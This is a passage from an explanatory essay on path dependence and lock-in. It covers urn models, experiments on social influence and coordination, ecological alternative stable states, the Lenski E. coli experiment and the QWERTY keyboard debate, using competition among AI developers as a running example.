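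The basic model leaves out new inventions, since only A and B can compete. If A already has 1,000 adopters and the bonus has no limit, a newcomer has to be more than 1,000 points better to attract anyone on its own. If the bonus stops at 10 points, the newcomer only has to be slightly more than 10 points better, no matter how many people use A. The profile *W. Brian Arthur* on Arthur's website gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over AltaVista as examples of a competitor that gets ahead and takes the market. Both winners arrived later and overtook an established rival, so these cases also show that a large lead can disappear.

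Sponsors, meaning firms that own a technology and can set its price, may overcome a bad start. The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains this with figures from another version of Arthur's model, in which all adopters have the same tastes. A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. A is worth more to each newcomer than an unused B, so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 after as many. The market locks in the worse technology every time, and chance plays no part.

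Liebowitz and Margolis, the critics of path dependence, argue that B's owner could prevent this by selling below cost at first. In this example, the first buyer would need a discount of 6 points, and the discount would shrink to zero after twenty sales, for a total of about 63 points. As B kept improving, its owner could raise the price and recover the money by about the fortieth sale. But the owner would have to know in advance that B would improve faster. Puffert replies that people often lack such foresight about new technologies, and that the market may lock in before anyone knows which is better.

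Sponsorship can also help the worse technology. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied *network effects*, the increasing returns that arise because a product is worth more to each user when others use it. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), they found that if only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one may win even if it is inferior.

Foresight can help buyers escape a bad standard. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms with the same preferences and full information don't get stuck with an inferior one. Suppose two firms each earn 3 from an old standard, 5 if both adopt a new one, and 1 if they use different standards. If the first switches, the second will follow, because 5 is better than 1. The first firm knows this, so it switches. But if it thinks there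 is only a 40% chance that the other will follow, it expects to earn 2.6 from switching and keeps the old standard. Both firms might then keep the old standard even though they would earn more if they both switched.

Expectations can also make lock-in worse. If buyers care about how many people will use a product in the future, a widespread belief that product A will win can make it win, even if the belief has little basis.

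Finally, Dosi and Kaniovski describe firms that cut prices until they reach a certain market share, then raise them to profit from their position. The high prices drive some customers to the rival, so the market can settle at either of two unequal divisions, neither a monopoly. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, add that in some models the starting shares affect which final shares are possible.

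### Increasing returns and path dependence can come apart

Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to determine the long-run result, and supports each half of the claim with an urn model.

The first urn starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Red is paired with maroon, and green with brown. After each draw, the ball goes back along with a new ball of its partner colour. Drawing a colour therefore makes it less likely next time, so no single colour has increasing returns. But if we count red and maroon as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is an ordinary Pólya urn, whose final share depends on early luck. Similarly, someone who has just bought a camera is less likely to buy another, but more likely to buy film that fits it.

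The second urn has increasing returns for both colours but only one possible outcome. It starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, so if the first draw is maroon, maroon's share rises from a third to two fifths. Drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls, and the batches get larger over time. Early maroon draws can slow brown's rise, but brown's share always approaches 100%.

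Page thinks the history of American cars resembled the second urn. Petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper to make as sales grew, but most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was much easier to supply than electricity. Page guesses that petrol would win nearly every time if history were rerun a million times. Arthur, by contrast, thinks petrol gained its decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been at least as good as a petrol car.

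Neither argument is conclusive. Good steam engines in the 1970s wouldn't show that the contest was close in the 1890s. Page's point about fuel supply is strong against electric cars but weaker against steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel.

Page also argues that early choices matter because they discourage the alternatives. For example, five people might be offered two rival typewriters at $5 each. Person 1 values either machine at $2, person 2 at $4, and so on up to $10 for person 5, and every existing owner of a machine adds $2 to its value for everyone else. Persons 3, 4 and 5 would buy either machine immediately. Person 2 would buy a machine once one other person owned it, and person 1 would buy it once two others did. If people are free to own both, everyone ends up with both, whichever sold first. The order matters only if buying one typewriter makes people less willing to buy the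 other. Arthur assumes this, because in his model each adopter chooses one technology and keeps it.

### One basin or several

A population of followers has two basins, but a fairly small minority of contrarians can merge them. Dosi and Kaniovski suggest mixing followers and contrarians. Suppose everyone asks three users, and most people copy the majority while the rest do the opposite. If one person in ten is a contrarian, there are still two basins, but the leading technology settles at about 85% of the market instead of taking all of it. If at least one in six is a contrarian, the slope at one half is no longer above 1, and the market always ends up evenly split. People who ignore popularity and toss a coin can also merge the basins, but they have to make up at least a third of the population.

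A lasting advantage for one side can also remove a basin. Suppose 5% of adopters always buy A, perhaps because a government requires its own offices to do so, and everyone else is a follower. B can still win most of the market, with A stuck at about 6%. But if more than one adopter in nine always buys A, B's basin disappears, and A takes over from any starting point. In the two-basin equation, a large enough change in the outside conditions h also removes a basin.

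It also matters whether choices are permanent. Page cites a theorem that a system is ergodic if it has a finite number of states, its rule never changes, and it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route. Arthur's model fails the third condition because the lead never comes back once it passes a barrier. Urns that keep filling fail the first because their number of states has no limit.

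One of Page's urns works like Pólya's, except that each added ball is removed after a fixed number of draws. This urn meets all three conditions, so early luck eventually stops mattering. A market with a fixed number of customers who regularly replace what they own is more like this urn than like Arthur's model. If nine in ten customers are followers and the rest are contrarians, one technology is still far ahead most of the time, but occasionally a run of chance choices puts the other in front. Such reversals are much rarer when there are more customers, just as they are when shocks are smaller in the two-basin equation.

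## Telling self-reinforcement from mere persistence

Suppose one company has the best AI model for ten years in a row. Its lead may be *self-reinforcing*, with customers drawn by the best model providing money and data that help make the next one better. But the company may simply have the best engineers, in which case it would probably have come out ahead from almost any starting position. Or an outside cause may sustain the lead, such as a government that reserves scarce chips for the company.

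All of these explanations fit the record, but they imply different futures. A lead that depended on a supply of chips will fade if the chips stop coming, while a self-reinforcing lead could survive. If the company led because it had better engineers, it should recover even after a run of bad luck puts it far behind. If its lead was self-reinforcing, the same bad luck may have handed the lead to a rival permanently.

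### State dependence and lasting differences

Labour economists have the same problem with unemployment, because people who have been out of work before are more likely to be out of work again. James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) gives two possible reasons. In *true state dependence*, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects, perhaps because skills fade. In *spurious state dependence*, people differed all along in ways that nobody measured, and past unemployment only shows who was always likely to struggle. A temporary jobs programme could reduce unemployment for years in the first case but would have no lasting effect in the second.

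Heckman illustrates this with urns, where drawing a red ball stands for losing a job. If each person's urn has its own fixed mix of balls, people who have often drawn red are more likely to draw it again, though no draw changes the odds. If everyone starts with the same mix and each red draw adds red balls to that person's urn, drawing red makes another red more likely. Persistence can also fade without any reinforcement. If someone swaps a few balls at random after every draw, whatever its colour, recent draws help predict the next one, but draws become less useful for this as they get older.

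We can sometimes tell these cases apart using records that follow the same people over time. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and drawing red adds another red ball while drawing black adds nothing. The chance of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the chance of black then red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The two orders are equally likely in a fixed urn, but also in a Pólya urn, so records alone let us detect only some kinds of reinforcement.

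Heckman applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to the work histories of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked recently made them more likely to be working, even after Heckman allowed for unmeasured differences between them. Among women aged 30 to 44, there was no clear effect. Ignoring the unmeasured differences made the estimated effect for the younger group about ten times as large. Heckman also had to assume, without being able to test it, that these differences affect whether women work but working doesn't affect them. If having a job makes someone more ambitious, the method could mistake reinforcement for a lasting difference.

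### What each test can rule out

There are several ways to get better evidence than a record of who stayed ahead.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record with a model in which nothing reinforces anything | That luck and fixed differences would often produce such a record | Causes missing from the model |
| Push the system and see whether it returns | That the state lasts only because nothing has disturbed it | Whether the force that restores it comes from inside or outside |
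| Reverse the conditions that changed it | That present conditions alone determine the state | Whether the system is just slow to recover |
| Measure how much a larger lead raises the next gain | That being ahead makes no difference | Whether the effect is strong enough to create separate end states |
| Run the history again | If runs differ, that the outcome was inevitable; if many agree, that it was a coin toss | Why the outcome lasts |

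Long leads can arise surprisingly often without reinforcement. Suppose two equally good companies compete for 20 contracts, and a fair coin decides each one. About 35% of the time, the company that wins the first contract never falls behind. A realistic baseline without reinforcement should also include lasting differences between the companies, such as one having better engineers.

Short records make such comparisons difficult. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) describes a way to measure this difficulty. The method fits two models to a record, one with stable conditions and one with conditions drifting toward a tipping point. It then simulates 500 histories from each model and checks how often it would confuse the two. It made no mistakes with 121 measurements from Antarctic ice, but with 16 measurements of a water-flea population, it could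 reduce false alarms only by missing more warnings. A yearly record of the AI industry since the deep-learning boom began in 2012 would be about as short as the water-flea record.

### Pushing the system and reversing the conditions

Ecologists have argued for decades about what counts as evidence of *alternative stable states*, meaning two or more attractors under the same outside conditions. *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems* (Knowlton, 2004) recounts Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa's 1983 criticism of the early examples. Some researchers had compared places with different physical conditions, or hadn't watched for long enough. In other cases, the difference lasted only because people kept disturbing the ecosystem.

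The debate produced stricter criteria. An alternative state has to last several generations and survive after the disturbance that caused it stops. Several well-known examples failed to meet them. Sea creatures that settled on underwater plates kept later arrivals out only until the original settlers died. Sea urchins stripped some seabeds of kelp, but the seabeds stayed bare only while people hunted the sea otters that eat urchins.

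The ban on comparing places with different conditions proved too strict, because organisms can create the conditions that favour them. Ghost shrimp, for example, prefer coarse sediment, and their burrowing makes sediment coarser. Companies can also create favourable conditions, so if the leading AI company benefits from friendly regulation, it matters whether the company used its lead to obtain that regulation.

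In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) reviewed 35 experiments. These changed a condition and then reversed it, disturbed an ecosystem, started copies of it from different mixtures of species, or tested whether identical copies diverged by chance. The reviewers required each state to last until all the original organisms had died and been replaced. Thirteen experiments found alternative stable states, eight found none, and fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, conclusively tested for hysteresis by reversing the conditions.

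Alternative states appeared in ten of the twelve conclusive laboratory experiments but only three of the nine in the field. Schröder and colleagues suggest that changeable outdoor conditions may prevent such states from forming, or that the states may just be harder to detect there. The AI industry is much more like the field than the laboratory. By the researchers' standard of complete replacement, a company's lead would count as stable only if it outlasted the company's current models, chips and staff.

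A system that hasn't returned to its earlier state after a disturbance may just be recovering slowly. In the early 1980s, disease killed more than 95% of one species of sea urchin across most of its Caribbean range, and the population showed little sign of recovery for nearly two decades. The survivors may have been too far apart to breed successfully, which could have held the population in a second stable state. But Knowlton points out that the population may have been recovering all along, too slowly for anyone to notice. Economists who study whether cities regained their former size after wartime bombing face the same difficulty.

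Shallow lakes are the textbook example of alternative stable states. In theory, water plants keep the water clear enough for more plants to grow, while algae in murky lakes block the light that plants need. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. In any one year, lakes with similar amounts of nutrients could differ widely in algae, which might suggest two states. But when Davidson and colleagues averaged five years of data, available for 99 of the lakes, nutrients explained over 80% of the variation. In their simulations of lakes that did have two states, averaging made the two groups easier to see, but the real lakes showed no split.

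Some lakes may still have two stable states. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plant and animal plankton separately in nine lakes and found patterns consistent with a jump between stable states in four of the eighteen cases. But the best-known example remains doubtful after decades of measurements, so a few years of stable market shares in AI would be weak evidence that those shares are self-reinforcing.

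### Measuring the feedback

Finding a feedback is not enough to show that a lead reinforces itself, because other forces may outweigh the feedback. In the earlier market of followers and contrarians, each buyer asks three users. Suppose 20% of buyers are contrarians and A has 60% of users. The next buyer then has about a 59% chance of choosing A. Popularity helps A, since buyers who ignored it would choose A only half the time. But 59% is below A's current share of 60%, so that share tends to fall.

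The number to measure is the slope from the urn models. It is how many percentage points the next buyer's chance of choosing A rises when A's share rises by one point. In this market, the slope is 0.9 near an even split, slightly too low for a small lead to grow.

To measure this in a real market, someone has to change A's lead without changing A itself. Otherwise, a product that keeps attracting buyers because it is good will look the same as one that attracts them because it is popular. Sociologists did this with songs in the Music Lab experiments by altering the download counts that listeners saw. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a windfall, such as a batch of chips that one company gets only because another customer cancelled an order. If that company then gained more customers in each of the following years than similar companies without the windfall, its lead would probably be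 reinforcing itself.

Experimenters can sometimes also vary the feedback. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* reports an experiment in which stronger feedback between organisms and their surroundings made the ecosystem's response to changing conditions look more hysteretic. This is better evidence than the presence of feedback alone, because it connects the feedback to the effect it is supposed to cause.

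### Slow recovery as a warning

A small push can show how strongly a system returns to its present state, with little risk of tipping it into another. In the two-basin equation, the upper attractor's pull weakens as conditions worsen. A small deviation shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in half a unit of time when h is 0, in about 1.2 units when h is −0.3, and in about 5.3 units when h is −0.38, just before the attractor vanishes.

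Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. They can look for it without disturbing the system themselves, because small natural shocks disturb most systems all the time. If recovery is slow, the effects of successive shocks add up, so the fluctuations get larger and each measurement looks more like the one before. In the equation, if the shocks were small enough, the variance (a measure of the fluctuations' size) would be about ten times as large at h = −0.38 as at h = 0.

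Researchers detected such signals in a lake experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added predators to the lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

But the same signs can appear when conditions aren't changing. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations that died out if they fell below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Shortly beforehand, many of these fluctuated more or had more similar successive measurements. A population that shrank a little usually recovered, so only a rapid series of losses could carry it past the threshold, and such a series can look like slowing down. Anyone who studied only the collapses might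 conclude that worsening conditions had caused them, and a historian who studies only fallen empires or failed companies runs the same risk.

Real records have also produced many false alarms. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five bee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. They scored each warning signal on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In daily temperatures, the size of the fluctuations scored 0.32 and the similarity of successive measurements scored 0.48. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that most warning signals in the lakes they studied did no better than chance.

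Even a real slowdown in recovery doesn't prove that a system has two stable states. In the bee models that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, a healthy colony shrinks steadily to nothing as more foragers die. Its recovery slows as it shrinks, even though it never has a second stable state to jump to.

### Running history again

Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with many copies of a system avoid the problem of studying only systems that collapsed. Nobody can rerun the AI industry, but a calculation shows how informative reruns would be. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. If convergence is true, every run ends the same way, though nobody knows in advance which. If the outcome is contingent, each run is a fair coin toss.

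A single run can't distinguish these views, because either outcome is possible under both. Two runs always agree under convergence but, like two coin tosses, agree only half the time under contingency, so agreement favours convergence by 2 to 1. Each further matching run doubles that ratio, so six matching runs favour convergence by 32 to 1. Someone who had thought contingency ten times as likely as convergence should then think convergence about three times as likely as contingency. A single run that ended differently would refute this strict form of convergence.

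The result is weaker if contingency allows one outcome to be more likely than the other. If one outcome has an 80% chance in every run, six runs all agree about 26% of the time, and the odds for convergence drop to less than 4 to 1. Agreement also doesn't show that the outcome reinforces itself. The same option might win every time because it is better or because the same outside cause favours it.

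Six leading AI developers are far from independent, so their agreement on an approach is weaker evidence that it was bound to win than six independent choices would be. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often move between companies. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and most depend on advanced chips from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. They also copy what works for their competitors.

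Suppose the outcome is contingent, but there is a 50% chance that a shared influence leads all six developers to the same choice, and otherwise each chooses independently by coin toss. The probability that they all agree is then 0.5 + 0.5/32, or about 52%. The odds in favour of convergence fall from 32 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, so the six developers provide slightly less evidence than two independent runs. Even if the chance of a shared influence were only 20%, the odds would be about 4.4 to 1, which is only slightly stronger evidence than three independent runs.

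Developers also share a history. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded. If that design succeeded partly by luck, the same luck influenced every developer that later adopted it, so agreement among them could not reveal it.

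## Laboratory experiments that repeat the same history

Experimenters have rerun small markets, group decisions and bacterial evolution many times from the same starting point. Some of these experiments end the same way nearly every time, while the outcomes of others depend on chance events during the run.

### Eight copies of one music market

In the Music Lab experiments, visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, for two experiments of about 7,000 each. In each experiment, a fifth of the participants chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, and each person saw how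 often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so each experiment produced eight histories of the same market.

A song's share of downloads in the independent group was the measure of its quality, meaning only its appeal to this audience.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, across all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another, the difference for that pair was 6 percentage points. Even people who choose independently produce slightly different results by chance, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into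 random halves and compared those too.

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and songs' shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. It also drew different participants, 74% female compared with 36% in the first, so the display may not explain the whole increase.

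Quality predicted success only loosely. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later reported in a *New York Times Magazine* article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), that a song among the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

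However, each world had only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, or roughly 20 per song, so a few early listeners could make a visible difference.

### Whether false popularity lasts

Salganik and Watts ran a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They let a popularity ranking form, then inverted it in two worlds by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on. New participants saw the false counts, and their own downloads added to those counts.

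The very best songs eventually recovered, but for most songs the false popularity became at least partly real. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded less music overall.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that the experiment ended too soon. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead. In all 20, the better song then won a larger share of new downloads than its displayed count would suggest, so the false lead was shrinking. Among the later downloads, the best song beat the worst 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other. The second result is essentially a tie, even though the best song had started at the bottom of a long list.

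Van de Rijt also reanalysed the 2006 experiments to see how closely the ranking of new downloads matched the ranking by quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average for the eight worlds of the first experiment rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.78 in the second, close to the 0.79 for independent listeners in the second half. In the second experiment, which ranked songs by popularity as many real websites do, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent listeners, and the match worsened in one world. The case for self-correction is therefore weaker in that market.

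Salganik and colleagues expected that adding participants would have changed little, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. This is compatible with much of van de Rijt's argument, because they measured how much a song's total market share varied, whereas van de Rijt asked whether worse songs stayed ahead of better ones. A slightly better song could end up with a lead far out of proportion to its quality in one world and a small lead in another, while staying ahead in both.

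Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found that download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A bad song at the top of the list therefore got many listeners, but most of them didn't download it, which would make its false popularity fade.

To test whether participants would fully correct a false lead, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 participants and seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of modern art or two fictional candidates for president. The worse option in each pair was the one less popular with an independent group, 31% to 41% of whom preferred it. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of more than 100 votes to fewer than 10. The first hundred participants split about evenly, but later ones increasingly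 chose the better option, which ended up ahead in all seven contests.

Correction can still take a long time. Van de Rijt gives the example of an option that 15% of people prefer but that 95% of early choosers happened to pick. Suppose the chance that the next person chooses it is always halfway between 15% and its current share. In the urn models' terms, the slope is one half, so the only attractor is 15%. If 100 people have already chosen, it takes about 420 more before the option loses its majority, and roughly 25,000 before its share falls to 20%. Someone who watched the first few hundred choices could easily mistake this slow decline for lock-in.

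The correction also depended on people seeing both options. In another condition, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer automatically recorded that choice. In two of the seven contests, the worse option then locked in because most people never got the chance to choose the better one, not because they had become more eager to follow the crowd.

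### Contests between platforms

Marketplaces and messaging services, unlike songs, become more useful as more people use them. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan gave groups of four people a choice between two trading platforms. Each group had two kinds of player, like buyers and sellers, and players earned more on a platform with more of the other kind. For the first five of fifteen rounds, everyone had to use the same platform, usually the worse one. After that, they could choose freely.

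In sixty contests among eighty participants, every market moved to a single platform, and it was always the better one. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, the better platform took longer to win when it charged a higher entry fee, but it still had 90% of the market after four rounds. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the theory of lock-in to an inferior platform "probably should be laid to rest".

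The absence of lock-in across sixty contests suggests that it is uncommon under these conditions, but doesn't rule it out. If one contest in twenty ended in lock-in, the chance of seeing none in sixty would be only about 5%, but if the true rate were one in fifty, it would be about 30%.

The conditions also made it fairly easy to leave the worse platform. In one version, described in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), each player earned 9 points a round after fees if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. A player who switched to the better platform alone earned 1 point, a loss of 6, but recovered that loss in three rounds if the others followed in the next round. Players chose again each round, without contracts, retraining or old equipment to replace, whereas adopters in Arthur's model can never switch.

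When Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 students, they got much the same result. They then increased the reward on one platform for being the only buyer with two sellers or the only seller with two buyers. This didn't change any player's best response to the others' choices. But in a version where the extra reward was on the worse platform, the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten rounds. Players who had happened to get the large reward apparently kept trying to get it again.

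These markets didn't lock in to the worse platform either. In the final set of rounds, 27% of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. But an early monopoly for the worse platform lowered the chance that a player chose the better one by about 10 percentage points, although the evidence for this was less certain under the original payoffs.

People become more cautious when they can't undo a choice. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested Farrell and Saloner's model of firms deciding whether to leave an old standard. Players followed others much as the model predicted, but they were more reluctant to go first than it predicted.

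Markets can also stay divided if players want different things. Hossain, Minor and Morgan's *Competing Matchmakers* (2011) found that markets always moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* adds that both platforms survived only if each suited a different kind of player, and that fit mattered substantially more than the difference in quality.

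### Groups that do get stuck

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found a much worse outcome in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person secretly picked a number from 1 to 7, which can represent their effort on a joint project. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone picked 1, each earned 70 cents. But anyone who picked 7 when someone else picked 1 earned only 10 cents.

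Any number from 1 to 7 could have been a stable outcome, because once everyone has picked the same number, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But in every group, the lowest number picked soon fell to 1 and stayed there. When the same two people played the game together every round, most pairs worked their way up to 7.

Group size matters so much because one cautious player is enough to spoil the result. If each player independently has a 90% chance of aiming high, both members of a pair aim high 81% of the time, but all members of a fifteen-person group do so only about 21% of the time. Players who lose money by aiming high then learn to aim lower.

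The large groups all reached the same bad outcome, so they didn't get stuck there by accident. In *Adaptive Behavior and Coordination Failure* (1997), Van Huyck, Battalio and Joseph Cook produced outcomes that did depend on accidents. Each player in a group of seven picked a number from 1 to 14, and earnings depended on the player's own number and the group's median, the middle number when all seven are put in order. The game had two stable outcomes, at 3, which paid 60 cents a round, and at 12, which paid $1.12. Groups whose first median was 7 or lower drifted toward 3, while groups that started at 8 or higher drifted toward 12.

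The groups followed the same pattern as the two-basin equation, with the boundary between 7 and 8. They all had the same rules, yet a slightly different first guess by one person could halve everyone's later earnings. But the experimenters had to design the payoffs carefully to get this result, and a typical first guess had to fall near the boundary.

### Why the results differ

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement among the popularity experiments to two numbers. One is the quality gap, the difference between the percentages of people who choose each option when both are equally popular. The other is how much an option's chance of being chosen jumps when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. The paper proves that if the jump is larger than the gap, the worse option can stay ahead permanently.

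For example, suppose that when A and B are tied, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that A's chance of being chosen is 35% when it is narrowly behind and 55% when it is narrowly ahead, a jump of 20 points. Once A gets clearly ahead, its market share can settle at 55% and stay there indefinitely. If the jump is only 6 points, A's chance is 48% even when it leads, so its lead tends to disappear.

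Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this on three sets of experiments. The worse option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of the 28 items where the jump exceeded the gap, but for only 5 of the other 29. In van de Rijt's seven contests, the gaps ranged from 18 to 38 points, too large for popularity to overcome. If the options had been closer in appeal, the same participants might well have locked in some of the worse ones.

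How people learn about others' choices affects the size of the jump. In an experiment by Michael Macy and colleagues, Americans saw whether Democrats or Republicans in their world were more likely to support a statement, but not by how much, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a landslide. For 19 of 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree became the stronger supporter in at least one of eight worlds. Participants in van de Rijt's experiment saw exact counts, so they could tell a narrow lead from a large one.

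In a third experiment, people answered 30 trivia questions after seeing earlier participants' answers. On 12 of the questions, the less appealing answer finished ahead in at least one run. Each run had only 100 participants, however, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might have corrected some of these majorities.

### Replaying evolution

The longest experiment of this kind uses bacteria. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. Each day, his team moves a small sample of each population to fresh food, and every 500 generations it freezes some of the bacteria, which can be revived later. Researchers can therefore restart a population from an earlier point in its history, whereas the music experiments had to use new people in every run. AI researchers can likewise resume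 a model's training from a saved copy.

The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. All of them evolved faster growth and larger cells. But the flasks also contained citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to eat it. Then one did, and its numbers grew sharply.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008). The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that prepared the way. Bacteria revived from any point in the population's past should have had the same small chance of evolving the ability if the first explanation was right, whereas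 later bacteria should have had a better chance if the second was right.

The researchers found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria frozen during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations sometimes evolved the ability again, and Blount and colleagues concluded that a mutation making this more likely had occurred by generation 20,000. So the decisive accident happened more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its effect. Without the frozen samples, a historian would probably have dated the turning point to when the population grew.

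The same innovation evolves much more easily under other conditions. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* with little or no food other than citrate. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, with the first necessary mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. Stronger and more sustained selection pressure repeatedly produced an outcome that had been contingent under Lenski's daily routine.

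## Contests between standards: keyboards and videotape

Real markets run only once, so historians have to infer how else they might have turned out. The most famous such argument is about the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the keyboard's history to argue that accidents long ago can keep a modern industry on a poor standard. Economists have disagreed about his argument ever since.

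### How QWERTY won, according to David

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the paper, and typebars that moved in quick succession often jammed. Sholes spent the next six years improving the machine, partly by rearranging the letters to reduce jams. He arrived at a layout close to modern QWERTY, which is named after the first six letters of its top row. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873.

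The machine sold slowly at $125. David estimates that the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then introduced machines that had no typebars to jam. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in its main row because those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main manufacturers of machines without typebars also began to offer QWERTY.

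David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was developed on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so QWERTY had the increasing returns of Arthur's model. Typists also found it hard to unlearn a layout, while rearranging the keys was getting cheaper for manufacturers, so it made economic sense to fit the machines to the typists. David thinks lock-in had happened by the mid-1890s.

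August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival layout with W. L. Dealey in 1936. According to David, wartime experiments by the US Navy showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work, but hardly anyone switched. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system" and kept it because each office and typist decided separately.

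### The tests of Dvorak's keyboard

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They mainly criticised the Navy report, which several academics had cited but no major library seemed to have. They found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International and describe it in *Typing Errors*, a version of their argument for Reason magazine.

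The Navy retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They started at 32 words a minute and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

Nobody knows how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak typists had scored well above average for dexterity, so 32 words a minute was surprisingly slow for them, and they might have improved a lot on any keyboard. The report gave no such scores for the QWERTY group. The Navy also measured the two groups' progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some early progress as part of the starting speed.

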